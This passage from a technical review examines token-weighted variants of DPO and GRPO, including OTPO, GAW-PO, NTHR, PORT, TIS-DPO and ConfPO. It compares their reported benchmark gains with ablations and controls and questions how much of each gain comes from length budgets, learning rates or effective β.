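| "." | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Weight of rejected token | 1.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.00 |

If the judge preferred the first answer because it sounds more certain, the preference depended on the word "probably". OTPO gives that word less than a third of the weight it gives "Canberra" in the same response.

The plan also suggests a better argument for OTPO than the majority vote. Because both responses have the same total weight, the weighted margin is a sum over the cells of the table:

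weighted margin = Σ amount × (chosen token's log-ratio − rejected token's log-ratio)

Each cell compares one chosen token with one rejected token, and the largest amounts go to pairs that play similar roles in their responses. A digression has no close counterpart, so it counts for little. This makes sense when the matched tokens differ, such as the right and the wrong city in the same position. But when the token and its context are identical, the two log-ratios are equal and the cell adds nothing to the margin. In the example, OTPO assigns 1.05 of its total of 2 to comparing "Canberra" with itself.

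*PLOT* (2026) also bases its preference loss on optimal transport, on the grounds that other token-level methods neglect how tokens relate to one another across the whole response.

### Results with AI judges and human raters

Li, Huzhang and colleagues trained the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and about 9,000 from HelpSteer2. For each prompt, the model wrote five or ten answers. ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SamPO and LDDPO are earlier methods for reducing length bias. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, while LDDPO lowers the weight of the tokens beyond the shorter response's length.

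| Model | Prompts | Initial | DPO | SamPO | LDDPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 22.92 | 48.14 | 52.17 | 52.10 | 53.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2 | 22.92 | 27.91 | 26.95 | 28.55 | 29.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 17.97 | 26.02 | 24.08 | 26.56 | 26.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HelpSteer2 | 17.97 | 19.99 | 18.58 | 20.29 | 20.50 |

Li, Huzhang and colleagues claim a relative gain of up to 10.9 per cent in their introduction, which amounts to 5.2 points in the first row. In the other rows, OTPO gained 0.5 to 1.7 points over DPO. With HelpSteer2 prompts, it also gained 2.8 points on Qwen-2.5-3B and 3.1 on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B with HelpSteer2, it beat DPO and 14 variants, although the runner-up, BCO, was 0.4 points behind.

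Li, Huzhang and colleagues mark all four of OTPO's scores in the table as better than the others with 99 per cent confidence. This is surprising for the last row, where OTPO leads LDDPO by 0.21 points, because a win rate near 20 per cent on 805 questions has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Such a test would also account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

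In the first row, however, OTPO's raw win rate was 47.58 per cent, below DPO's 51.52 and LDDPO's 51.72. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and OTPO's were about 6 per cent shorter than the initial model's, while DPO's were 14 per cent longer.

OTPO also did worse than DPO at grade-school mathematics in this setting. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.6 per cent before training to 70.5, while DPO's fell to 75.0 and SamPO's to 70.4. SamPO also gives both responses the same total weight but ignores similarity, so the equal totals are a more likely cause of OTPO's drop than the transport weights. OTPO's score didn't fall in the other three settings.

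For summarisation, Li, Huzhang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with pairs of summaries. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen summaries, then trained it on the existing pairs. GPT-4o compared its summaries of 256 posts with the base model's. OTPO's win rate exceeded that of SamPO, the best of the other methods, by 8.6 per cent. But any summary of more than 48 words counted as a loss, so a method that shortens the output could win without improving the content.

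Two human raters also compared answers from the trained Llama-3-8B models with those of the initial model on 50 questions. A tie counted as half a win.

| Method | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46% | 50% |
| SimPO | 56% | 54% |
| SamPO | 48% | 46% |
| LDDPO | 56% | 48% |
| OTPO | 62% | 64% |

Both raters put OTPO first, but its lead over SimPO was only three to five questions, and their judgements had a correlation of just 0.37. They didn't prefer DPO to the untrained model, even though DPO had more than doubled the win rate with the AI judge. The guidelines asked raters to consider conciseness, which may have counted against DPO's longer answers.

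### What the length budget contributes

The gain of 5.2 points could come from the transport weights, the equal totals or both. Li, Huzhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback prompts by changing one part of the method at a time. The "similarity" version uses cosine similarity to compare each token's vector with the average vector of the other response, then divides the budget among the tokens with a softmax.

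| Token weights | Total weight of each response | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | its own length | 48.14 | 51.52 | +14% |
| Transport | its own length | 48.51 | 52.12 | +14% |
| Transport | longer response's length | 49.85 | 44.77 | −5% |
| Transport | average of both lengths | 52.79 | 46.69 | −6% |
| Equal | shorter response's length | 52.60 | 46.36 | −5% |
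| Similarity | shorter response's length | 53.28 | 46.09 | −7% |
| Transport (OTPO) | shorter response's length | 53.37 | 47.58 | −6% |
| Transport | whatever the plan moves | 26.38 | 26.07 | +2% |

Equal weights with OTPO's budget score 52.60, which accounts for about 4.5 points of OTPO's 5.2-point gain over DPO. Transport weights without equal totals gain only 0.4 points over DPO. With the budget, transport weights score 0.8 points higher than equal weights and 0.1 higher than the simpler similarity weights. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small can't show that matching tokens helps.

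Answer length also depends on the total weights. Both versions that leave each response's total equal to its own length made answers 14 per cent longer, while all five versions with equal totals made them 5 to 7 per cent shorter. In the last row, OTPO doesn't rescale the plan and barely improves on the initial model. Li, Huzhang and colleagues attribute this to large swings in total weight from pair to pair.

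The total weight, which is equal for both responses, also matters. Setting it to the longer response's length instead of the shorter one's multiplies every weight in the pair by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising β for that pair. If the responses have 100 and 300 tokens, β is effectively tripled. Performance fell by 3.5 points with the longer length, although the answers stayed almost as short. The smaller total may work better because it limits the influence of pairs with very unequal lengths, but the ablation doesn't test this.

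A lower effective β might also explain some of OTPO's gain, because OTPO's budget never gives a response more total weight than DPO does and often gives it less. Li, Huzhang and colleagues tuned β on DPO, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an untuned baseline. But the best value for Llama-3-8B was 0.01, the lowest of the three they tried, so DPO might have improved further with a smaller β.

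The ablation result may also not hold for other data. SamPO resembles the equal-weight version but drops tokens at random instead of lowering all their weights. It gained 4.0 points in the ablation's setting but fell below DPO in the other three, where OTPO still improved. Either the transport weights contribute more in those three settings or random dropping does harm, and only testing equal weights there could show which.

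It is also unclear why equal totals help. Li, Huzhang and colleagues argue that DPO makes answers longer because the chosen response is usually the longer one. But in all four settings in their data, the chosen response is shorter in more than half of the pairs, by 24 to 91 tokens on average. Equal totals may instead help by limiting displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training. When the rejected response is longer, equal weights under the budget reduce the weight of each rejected token and leave the chosen tokens at 1, which can prevent displacement. The effect is reversed for pairs with a longer chosen response. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking the probability of the chosen responses during training.

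### A test by another group

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their method with OTPO and other baselines in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The base version had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | AlpacaEval (raw) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
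|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Base | OTPO | 24.24 | 14.43 | 6.22 | 46.31 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Instruct | OTPO | 51.26 | 44.65 | 6.91 | 52.60 |

OTPO again improved the length-controlled win rate, by 1.4 and 2.2 points, but not the raw win rate. On the other benchmarks, the results differed in direction between the two models. A version of DPO with a length penalty and equal token weights reached 52.11 per cent on the instruct model, slightly above OTPO, but only 20.94 per cent on the base model. Controlling length can therefore match OTPO in one setting, but this way of controlling it did not work in both.

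### How opposite rules can both report gains

The weights that AAO and OTPO assign differ less than their rules suggest because the two methods measure similarity differently. AAO compares input embeddings, so two copies of a word always match, whatever their contexts. OTPO compares last-layer hidden states, from which the model predicts the next token. If two otherwise identical sentences end in "Canberra" and "Sydney", a full stop follows both names, so their last-layer states may be close. If so, OTPO would give high weights to the two words that decide the preference, and AAO would also keep them at full weight if their input embeddings were different enough.

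The same may be true of the arithmetic example with "2 + 3 = 5" and "2 + 2 = 4", where AAO ignores the wrong second "2". In OTPO, the nearest counterpart to that "2" is probably the "3" in the same position, since an equals sign follows both, so the mistake would keep a substantial weight. Comparing the two methods' weights on the same pairs would test this conjecture about the hidden states.

The rules do conflict over unmatched text. The following table uses "Canberra." and "Canberra, probably" again. Its AAO entries assume that only the two copies of "Canberra" match.

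| Token | DPO | Equal weights, OTPO's budget | OTPO | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen "Canberra" | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Chosen "." | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Rejected "Canberra" | 1 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Rejected "," | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Rejected "probably" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Net weight on "Canberra" | 0 | +0.33 | +0.19 | 0 |

The opposite rules have similar effects on the shared opening. AAO removes both the upward and downward pushes on "Canberra", while OTPO strengthens both, but most of the extra weight cancels out. OTPO still pushes the opening up slightly because the rejected response is longer. Its total weight is fixed, so high weights on the opening leave less for the tokens that follow and weaken their training signal.

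At "probably", AAO's push is more than twice as strong as OTPO's. AAO's rule is better here because the judge objected to that word. If the rejected response contained a wrong answer and a long, harmless digression, OTPO would waste less of the update on the digression. OTPO would also push less on improbable words that have no counterpart and can cause squeezing. Which case is more common depends on the data and can't be determined from the win rates.

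A simpler explanation for the two sets of gains is that each method changes something besides the similarity weights. The OTPO ablation supports this directly, at least in one setting, since equal total weights produce most of the improvement. AAO has no length budget, but the likelihood term that Li, Yin and colleagues added could have had the same effect, although this is a conjecture. Both methods may also benefit from a lower effective β, because AAO removes the weight of every exact match and OTPO reduces the longer response's total weight.

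The training pairs differ too. OTPO's main results come from training on answers that the model itself wrote, where the majority-vote argument should be strongest. Li, Yin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose standard responses come from a variety of other models, according to Huang and colleagues. The words shared in such pairs may be mostly grammatical filler, in which case lowering their weight would lose little. The tests by Huang and colleagues offer only weak evidence on this point, because they trained the instruct model on its own answers and the base model on other models' answers, so the effect of the answers' source can't be separated from that of the starting model. OTPO's length-controlled gain was slightly larger with the model's own answers, but on Arena-Hard it gained 7.8 points with other models' answers and lost 1.4 with the model's own.

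## Weighting rejected tokens by the direction of their gradients

AAO and OTPO both use the similarity of two vectors to estimate how training on one token will affect another. GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, estimates this effect more directly by comparing the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the chosen response. If the two gradients point in similar directions, making the rejected token less likely would also make the chosen response less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. All chosen tokens have a weight of 1.

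GAW-PO scored about one point higher than standard DPO on average over 11 benchmarks, but it used a learning rate five times as high. Training with a very low β gives better evidence. In that setting, gradient weights scored two points higher than equal weights with the same average, though more than half of that difference came from a single programming benchmark.

### From gradients to weights

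The inner product of a rejected token's gradient with the chosen response's gradient is the token's share of the earlier term a·b, so it estimates how much the chosen response's log-probability falls when DPO pushes the token down. If the inner product is negative, the log-probability rises instead, as with "Sydney" and "Canberra".

GAW-PO computes two such scores for each rejected token. One uses the direction of the chosen response in the same pair, and the other uses the average direction of all the chosen responses in the dataset, which represents things they have in common, such as grammar or format. The larger of the two becomes the token's score. GAW-PO then divides by the largest absolute score in the rejected response and applies the sigmoid function:

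weight = σ( −score / largest absolute score )

The scores in this table are invented:

| Rejected token | Pair score | Dataset score | Larger score | Divided by 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "is" | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| "Sydney" | −4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| "." | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.47 |

Dutulescu and colleagues take the larger score as a precaution, so that a token gets a weaker penalty if either direction supports it. But this can also hide a token's conflict with the chosen response. "Sydney" opposes its own chosen response as strongly as "capital" agrees with it, yet its weight is barely above one half, when the pair score alone would have given 0.73. The dataset direction is an average of some 209,000 directions that partly disagree, so it is shorter than a typical single direction, and dataset scores should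 usually be close to zero. Taking the maximum will therefore tend to replace a strongly negative pair score with a number near zero. In the experiments, the pair score was the larger one for 79 per cent of tokens. The other 21 per cent probably include many of the tokens that conflict with the chosen response.

GAW-PO also adjusts the chosen direction by multiplying each chosen token's gradient by 1/(2(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. Without this correction, "Canberra", at a probability of 0.5, would have a gradient 25 times as large as that of "of", at 0.98, and a few surprising tokens would dominate the direction. The correction makes a token that the model already predicts with near certainty count as much as the one that answers the question. The score therefore measures agreement with the response as a whole, and no longer equals the expected loss in the response's log-probability.

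### Scoring tokens without storing their gradients

A gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries, and GAW-PO needs one for every rejected token. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the computing resources this takes in two ways.

Dutulescu and colleagues first restrict the gradients to a smaller set of parameters. They use PiSSA, a method that splits each of the model's weight matrices into a main part, built from the matrix's 64 strongest components, and a remainder. PiSSA writes the main part as the product of two thin matrices, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The gradient with respect to the thin matrices has about 160 million entries. The researchers use these matrices only to measure gradients, and then train the full model.

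They trust the smaller gradients because PiSSA training runs have similar losses and gradient sizes to full training runs. This support is indirect, because two runs can have similar loss curves even if the inner products between individual tokens differ. They leave to future work a comparison with full gradients and a study of how the number of components affects the weights.

Even the smaller gradients would take up too much memory. For a rejected response of 500 tokens, they have 80 billion entries in total, more than ten times the number of parameters in the model. But GAW-PO needs only the inner products. If the parameters move a tiny distance along the chosen direction, each rejected token's log-probability changes by that distance times the inner product of its gradient with that direction. Forward-mode automatic differentiation calculates these rates of change for all tokens in one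 pass through the model. One pass gives the pair scores and another gives the dataset scores, and neither forms the gradient of any individual token. *VCORE* (2025) uses a similar shortcut to weight tokens in supervised training on step-by-step reasoning, where a separate backward pass for each token would be too slow.

Scoring the whole dataset took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. A single run, including scoring, therefore takes about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. The weights can be reused, so over ten runs on the same data the extra compute falls to 16 per cent.

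The weights can go out of date, however, because they come from the model before preference training and stay fixed while its gradients change. *AlphaToken* (2026), which scores response tokens by how well their gradients agree with a validation objective, points out that scores based on a token's own gradient also leave out the token's effect as context for later predictions.

### Half the penalty and a push on shared openings

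After the division, every score lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between σ(−1) and σ(1) (about 0.27 and 0.73). Dutulescu and colleagues describe the weights as lying between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens closer to 1, but their formula can't produce a weight above 0.73. Every rejected token therefore keeps between about 27% and 73% of its penalty, with the most harmful tokens keeping the most. No weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another.

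The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses. As in the earlier example with a single weight v, a smaller penalty can prevent displacement by itself, but it can also let the rejected response become more likely.

Take the earlier example of "capital" and "Australia", which tracks a single output vector. The gradient of the rejected copy is the same for both words. After the correction for probability, so is the gradient of the chosen copy, and both words get the same score. If that is the highest score in the response, both get a weight of 0.27:

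| Token | Method | Score change in chosen context | Score change in rejected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | DPO | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| "capital" | GAW-PO | +0.55 | +0.37 |
| "Australia" | DPO | −0.46 | −0.62 |
| "Australia" | GAW-PO | −0.05 | −0.11 |

GAW-PO removes most of the damage to "Australia" in the chosen response. But it makes "capital" more likely after "Sydney is the", whereas DPO correctly made it less likely. The gap between the two contexts still widens for both words, though more slowly than with DPO.

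Near-synonyms behave in the same way. In the earlier example, where the model should prefer "No" to "Never", DPO changed the log-probabilities by −0.03 for "No", −0.25 for "Never" and +0.28 for "Yes". GAW-PO gives "Never" a weight of 0.27, because its gradient agrees with that of "No" and it is the only token in the response. With this weight, the changes are +0.30 for "No", +0.26 for "Never" and −0.56 for "Yes". Training no longer makes the opposite answer more likely, but the model learns much less about the difference between "No" and "Never".

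In standard DPO, the pushes on an identical opening cancel exactly. In GAW-PO, each token of the opening has a weight of 1 in the chosen response and at most 0.73 in the rejected one, which leaves a net upward push with a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. Tokens in a shared opening have exactly the same gradient in both responses, so many of them should score highly and have a net push near the top of this range.

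GAW-PO therefore includes some imitation of the chosen response, like the likelihood terms deliberately included in AAO and in the work of Fodeh and colleagues. The loss can fall even when the model learns nothing about the preference. For example, if the chosen and rejected responses each have 100 tokens and every token log-ratio rises by 0.1, the ordinary margin stays at zero. With an average weight of 0.489 on the rejected tokens, the weighted margin grows by 10 − 4.89 = 5.11.

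### Which tokens keep their penalty

Dutulescu and colleagues show the token weights for three rejected responses. In one, the prompt asks the model to extract drug combinations from a sentence about cancer research and return only a JSON array. The response wraps the array in a code block, lists a gene and a laboratory technique as a drug combination, and gives the real combination the wrong label. The opening code-block marker and the first piece of the gene's name get high weights, but the closing marker and the piece that completes the name get low ones. The correctly copied drug names also get low weights.

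The same opening marker gets a low weight in another response whose prompt doesn't forbid it. In a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. AAO couldn't make these distinctions because it doesn't use context.

The low weights after an error make sense if the error leads naturally to what follows. For example, once a response has opened a code block, closing it is correct. But three selected examples can't show how often the error gets a high weight, and the paper's shading shows which weights are higher but not their values.

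### The main comparison

The test used the same training data and benchmarks as the AAO test described earlier. GAW-PO had an average score of 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO. The best of the other methods was TIS-DPO, which estimates token weights from two contrasting models and averaged 41.34. GAW-PO had the highest score on eight of the 11 benchmarks.

Two benchmarks account for almost three quarters of GAW-PO's lead over DPO in average score. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.4 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.4 on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, compared with 33.3 for DPO and 31.5 for the model before preference training.

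A more serious problem with the comparison is that DPO and most of the other baselines used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while GAW-PO used 10⁻⁵, according to the paper's appendix. The lower rate is a reasonable choice for DPO because it follows the recipe of the model's developers. But any method might improve on these benchmarks with a higher rate, so the table can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the learning rate.

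A second experiment, in which both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, suggests that the learning rate explains much of the lead. Dutulescu and colleagues tried seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002 and report that the two methods behaved similarly at the higher values. The main comparison used β = 0.1.

### Training with a very low β

DPO did best at a β of around 0.02, where it was competitive with GAW-PO and sometimes better. At lower values its score fell steeply, and by 0.002 it had lost almost all of its performance. GAW-PO kept improving as β decreased and reached 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any value of β.

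A low β stops the pushes from weakening once the model separates a pair well. With β = 0.1, a margin of 30 reduces them to about a tenth of their starting strength, but with β = 0.002 the same reduction requires a margin of 1,500. Lowering β also scales down all the pushes, but the optimiser, AdamW, largely undoes this by adjusting its steps to the recent size of the gradients. DPO therefore keeps pushing down every token of the rejected responses, including correct ones, long after the model has learned the preference.

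To test whether GAW-PO still works only because it halves the penalty, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. They also tried a version of GAW-PO that clusters the chosen gradients and uses each cluster's average instead of a single average for the dataset. The table shows the two-cluster version.

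| Benchmark | Before preference training | GAW-PO | GAW-PO, two clusters | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 68.8 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| MBPP+ | 56.4 | 59.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.3 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| BBH | 44.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| MATH | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
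| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 46.60 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| Average without HumanEval+ | 37.0 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

Equal weights prevent the collapse and give scores well above those of every method in the main comparison. Most of the benefit at low β therefore comes from penalising rejected responses less, which requires no gradients or similarity measure. On MATH, the choice of weights makes no difference.

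Gradient weights add 2.09 points to the average, and HumanEval+, a test of short Python programs, contributes 56 per cent of this. The version with two clusters scored 63 on that benchmark, almost the same as equal weights, although its weights also come from gradients. With four or eight clusters, the score was back at about 76. This jump between similar versions suggests that HumanEval+ scores are unstable at this β, so they are weak evidence for gradient weights. Without that benchmark, gradient weights lead equal weights by 1.0 point, and the version with two clusters leads by 0.9. This smaller advantage is more credible because both versions show it and much of it comes from BBH, LiveCodeBench and MMLU.

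The random control differs from GAW-PO in the spread of its weights as well as in how it assigns them, which makes the comparison less informative. Its weights range from 0 to 1, while those of GAW-PO stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would be a better test because it would keep the spread the same. The experiments also don't track the probability of the chosen responses, so they don't show whether GAW-PO works by reducing displacement.

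### The same idea in reinforcement learning

A year earlier, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* introduced a similar method for GRPO, negative token hidden reward (NTHR). GRPO compares several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same score, so it penalises correct steps in a wrong answer as much as the mistake. *DaGRPO* (2025) notes that, as in DPO, the gradients nearly cancel when a token has the same context in a correct and an incorrect answer. NTHR addresses the tokens whose gradients don't cancel.

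NTHR scores each token of an incorrect answer against every token of the correct answers. For each pair, it multiplies the inner product of the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens by the inner product of their prediction errors. A prediction error is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the actual token is 1 minus its predicted probability, and every other entry is minus that token's predicted probability. The product equals the inner product of the two tokens' gradients with respect to the output vectors. NTHR thus keeps the inner products of the prediction errors as coefficients, which the CHES score of Razin and colleagues replaces with 1.

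The score takes little extra compute because GRPO already computes the hidden states. Calculating it took 22 of the 522 seconds in a typical training step. But the score leaves out how training changes the hidden states, and those changes caused the problem with "No" and "Never". In that example, the output vectors alone give an inner product of −0.03, so NTHR would not protect "Never". Including changes to the hidden state raises the score to +0.45.

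NTHR reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold based on the influence of the correct answers on one another. It multiplies their penalty by 2 × |0.5 − p|, where p is the share of correct answers. If four of eight answers are correct, these tokens get no penalty, and if six are correct, the penalty is halved. In one example, an incorrect answer counts the odd primes below 30 using the right steps but leaves out 29. Its high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

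The researchers tested whether the score finds harmful tokens. They took one GRPO step on a single question, measured the change in the probability of the correct answers, and restored the model before trying the next question. On every question shown, removing the penalty from the tokens the score selected raised this probability more than standard GRPO did. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. This test is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a benchmark score, and GAW-PO has no equivalent.

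The gains in accuracy are less certain. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training data | Before | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

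NTHR is ahead in every row, but two of the benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and the AMC set has 40. One additional AIME question accounts for most of the gain in the third row, and five AMC questions account for all of the gain in the last row.

These controls gave a different result from GAW-PO's. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reducing the penalty on all tokens of incorrect answers gave an average of 40.00, and removing it entirely gave 39.84, both below standard GRPO. A weaker penalty therefore did not improve GRPO, whereas it prevented DPO from collapsing at low β. GRPO may be less prone to this collapse because it trains on new answers from the current model. The formula for the reduction also matters. Multiplying the penalty by p instead gave NTHR a score of 40.60 on the same model, again below GRPO.

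### Opposite weights again

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, extended the score to the tokens of correct answers. They kept only the tokens with a large positive or negative score, then gave more weight to those that make the correct answers more likely and less to the others, or did the reverse. They expected the first rule to improve the model's single best answer, and the reverse to preserve variety and so improve the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct.

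| Model | Measure | GRPO | More weight to helpful tokens | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | One answer | 10.0 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best of 256 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | One answer | 34.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Best of 256 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One answer | 42.7 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best of 256 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 80.0 |

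The results fit the expectation in all three models for 256 attempts, but only in the largest model for single answers. In the other two, both rules beat GRPO on single answers and the reverse rule did as well or slightly better, so the direction of the weights made little difference.

Selecting influential tokens may matter more than the sign of their influence. Deng and colleagues found that the tokens with large scores often overlapped by about 90 per cent with the tokens the model was most uncertain about predicting. A confident prediction has a small error and therefore a small gradient. The scores in GAW-PO also grow with the length of the rejected token's gradient, so the highest and lowest weights should fall mostly on uncertain tokens. A control that weights tokens by uncertainty alone would show how much the direction of the gradient adds.

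### When the preference label may be wrong

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of gradients instead of their direction, for data in which some pairs have the chosen and rejected responses swapped. It compares the responses position by position and derives a weight that falls as the label becomes more likely to be wrong and as the size of the difference between the two tokens' gradients grows. In the Australia pair, this difference is zero for the shared opening and large for "Canberra" and "Sydney", so the words that decide the preference get the least weight. This makes sense only if the label may be wrong, because those words do the most damage in a swapped pair. If the label is certain to be right, the formula gives every position the same weight.

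In practice, Zhu and colleagues rank all tokens in a batch by probability instead of computing gradients, and lower the weight where the rejected token ranks above the chosen one. The difference in rank has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for only about a fifth of that quantity's variation. The two responses share one weight at each position, so an identical opening still cancels, unlike in GAW-PO.

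With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 67.6 per cent on the AlpacaFarm dataset when trained with PORT, compared with 56.8 per cent with DPO. The best other method, which filters the training data, reached 64.8 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, that method reached 53.8 per cent and PORT 53.6. The comparison includes no other method that weights tokens. With the settings Zhu and colleagues used, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT also raises the effective β. A control with a constant weight of 1.5 would show how much of the gain comes from the higher effective β.

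## Token weights that do not measure similarity, and what a weighted loss guarantees

AAO, OTPO and GAW-PO all weight tokens by comparing the two responses. Other methods use different signals, such as the model's confidence in a token or its attention to that token when it evaluates the responses. These methods don't identify shared tokens or near-synonyms, but their weights still affect training on those tokens.

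Standard DPO exactly solves the problem of earning reward while staying close to the reference model. Token weights change the loss, so they may break this guarantee. The guarantee still holds if each weight is fixed in advance and depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. AAO, OTPO and GAW-PO do not meet this condition, and neither do the five main alternatives.

### The gap between two helper models

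TIS-DPO estimates a token's importance with two helper models, one that favours good responses and one that favours bad ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, take the log of the token's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. They treat this gap as an estimate of the token's reward and limit it to between −0.5 and 1.5. The weights are:

- chosen tokens: exp(gap)
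- rejected tokens: exp(−gap)

Token weights therefore lie between 0.61 and 4.48 in chosen responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones, so the method can raise the probability of a good token much more strongly than it can lower the probability of a bad one.

Both copies of a token in an identical opening have the same gap but different weights. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.22 in the chosen response and 0.82 in the rejected one, so the token gets a net upward push of 0.40. A negative gap gives a net downward push. How TIS-DPO trains a shared opening therefore depends on what the helper models learned from the rest of the dataset, not from the pair itself.

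Liu and colleagues built the helper models in three ways. They gave one model two contrasting prompts ("You are a harmless Assistant" and its opposite), fine-tuned one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones, or trained two models with DPO, one of them on reversed pairs. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama-Guard classified as safe.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B, HH-RLHF |
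|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned helpers | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO helpers | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

Trained helpers make a large difference, unlike prompts, which make almost none. The prompt version's results on Llama 2 may contain a copying error, since all eight safety, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores are identical to those of another baseline, TDPO.

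Setting every weight to 1 reduced the share of safe answers from 96.7 to 74.9 per cent, so the weights produce nearly all of the gain. Random weights gave only 21 per cent, but Liu and colleagues drew them from between −0.5 and 1.5. About a quarter would have been negative, which pushes tokens in the wrong direction, so this control is weak evidence about the quality of the estimated weights.

Other groups found smaller gains on different tasks. TIS-DPO beat DPO by an average of 0.3 points in the test by Dutulescu and colleagues, and by 3.4 points in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

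### Low confidence

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) needs no helper models. It compares each token's probability with the average for its response. Tokens at or below the average keep their weight, and all others get zero. About 40 per cent of tokens kept their weight at the start of training, and 45 to 49 per cent did at the end.

The rule is a low-compute substitute for measuring gradients. Yoon and colleagues found that a few tokens have much larger gradients than the rest, and that the model assigns low probability to most of these. When they trained only on high-probability tokens, the model learned to distinguish preferred from dispreferred responses at those tokens, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 didn't improve. Training only on low-probability tokens worked better than training on all of them. This fits the finding of Saini and colleagues that frequent tokens carry little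 information about preferences.

Most of the experiments apply the rule to SimPO, where it raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 to 2.1 points in the four models. Selecting the same number of tokens at random lowered it by 3.0 and 3.8 points in the two models tested. Applied to DPO, the rule raised the win rate from 18.1 to 23.3 per cent on Mistral 7B and from 25.4 to 29.4 per cent on Llama 3 8B. These gains are less certain, because the DPO scores come from models that another group trained and published. Dropping more than half of the tokens also lowers the effective β.

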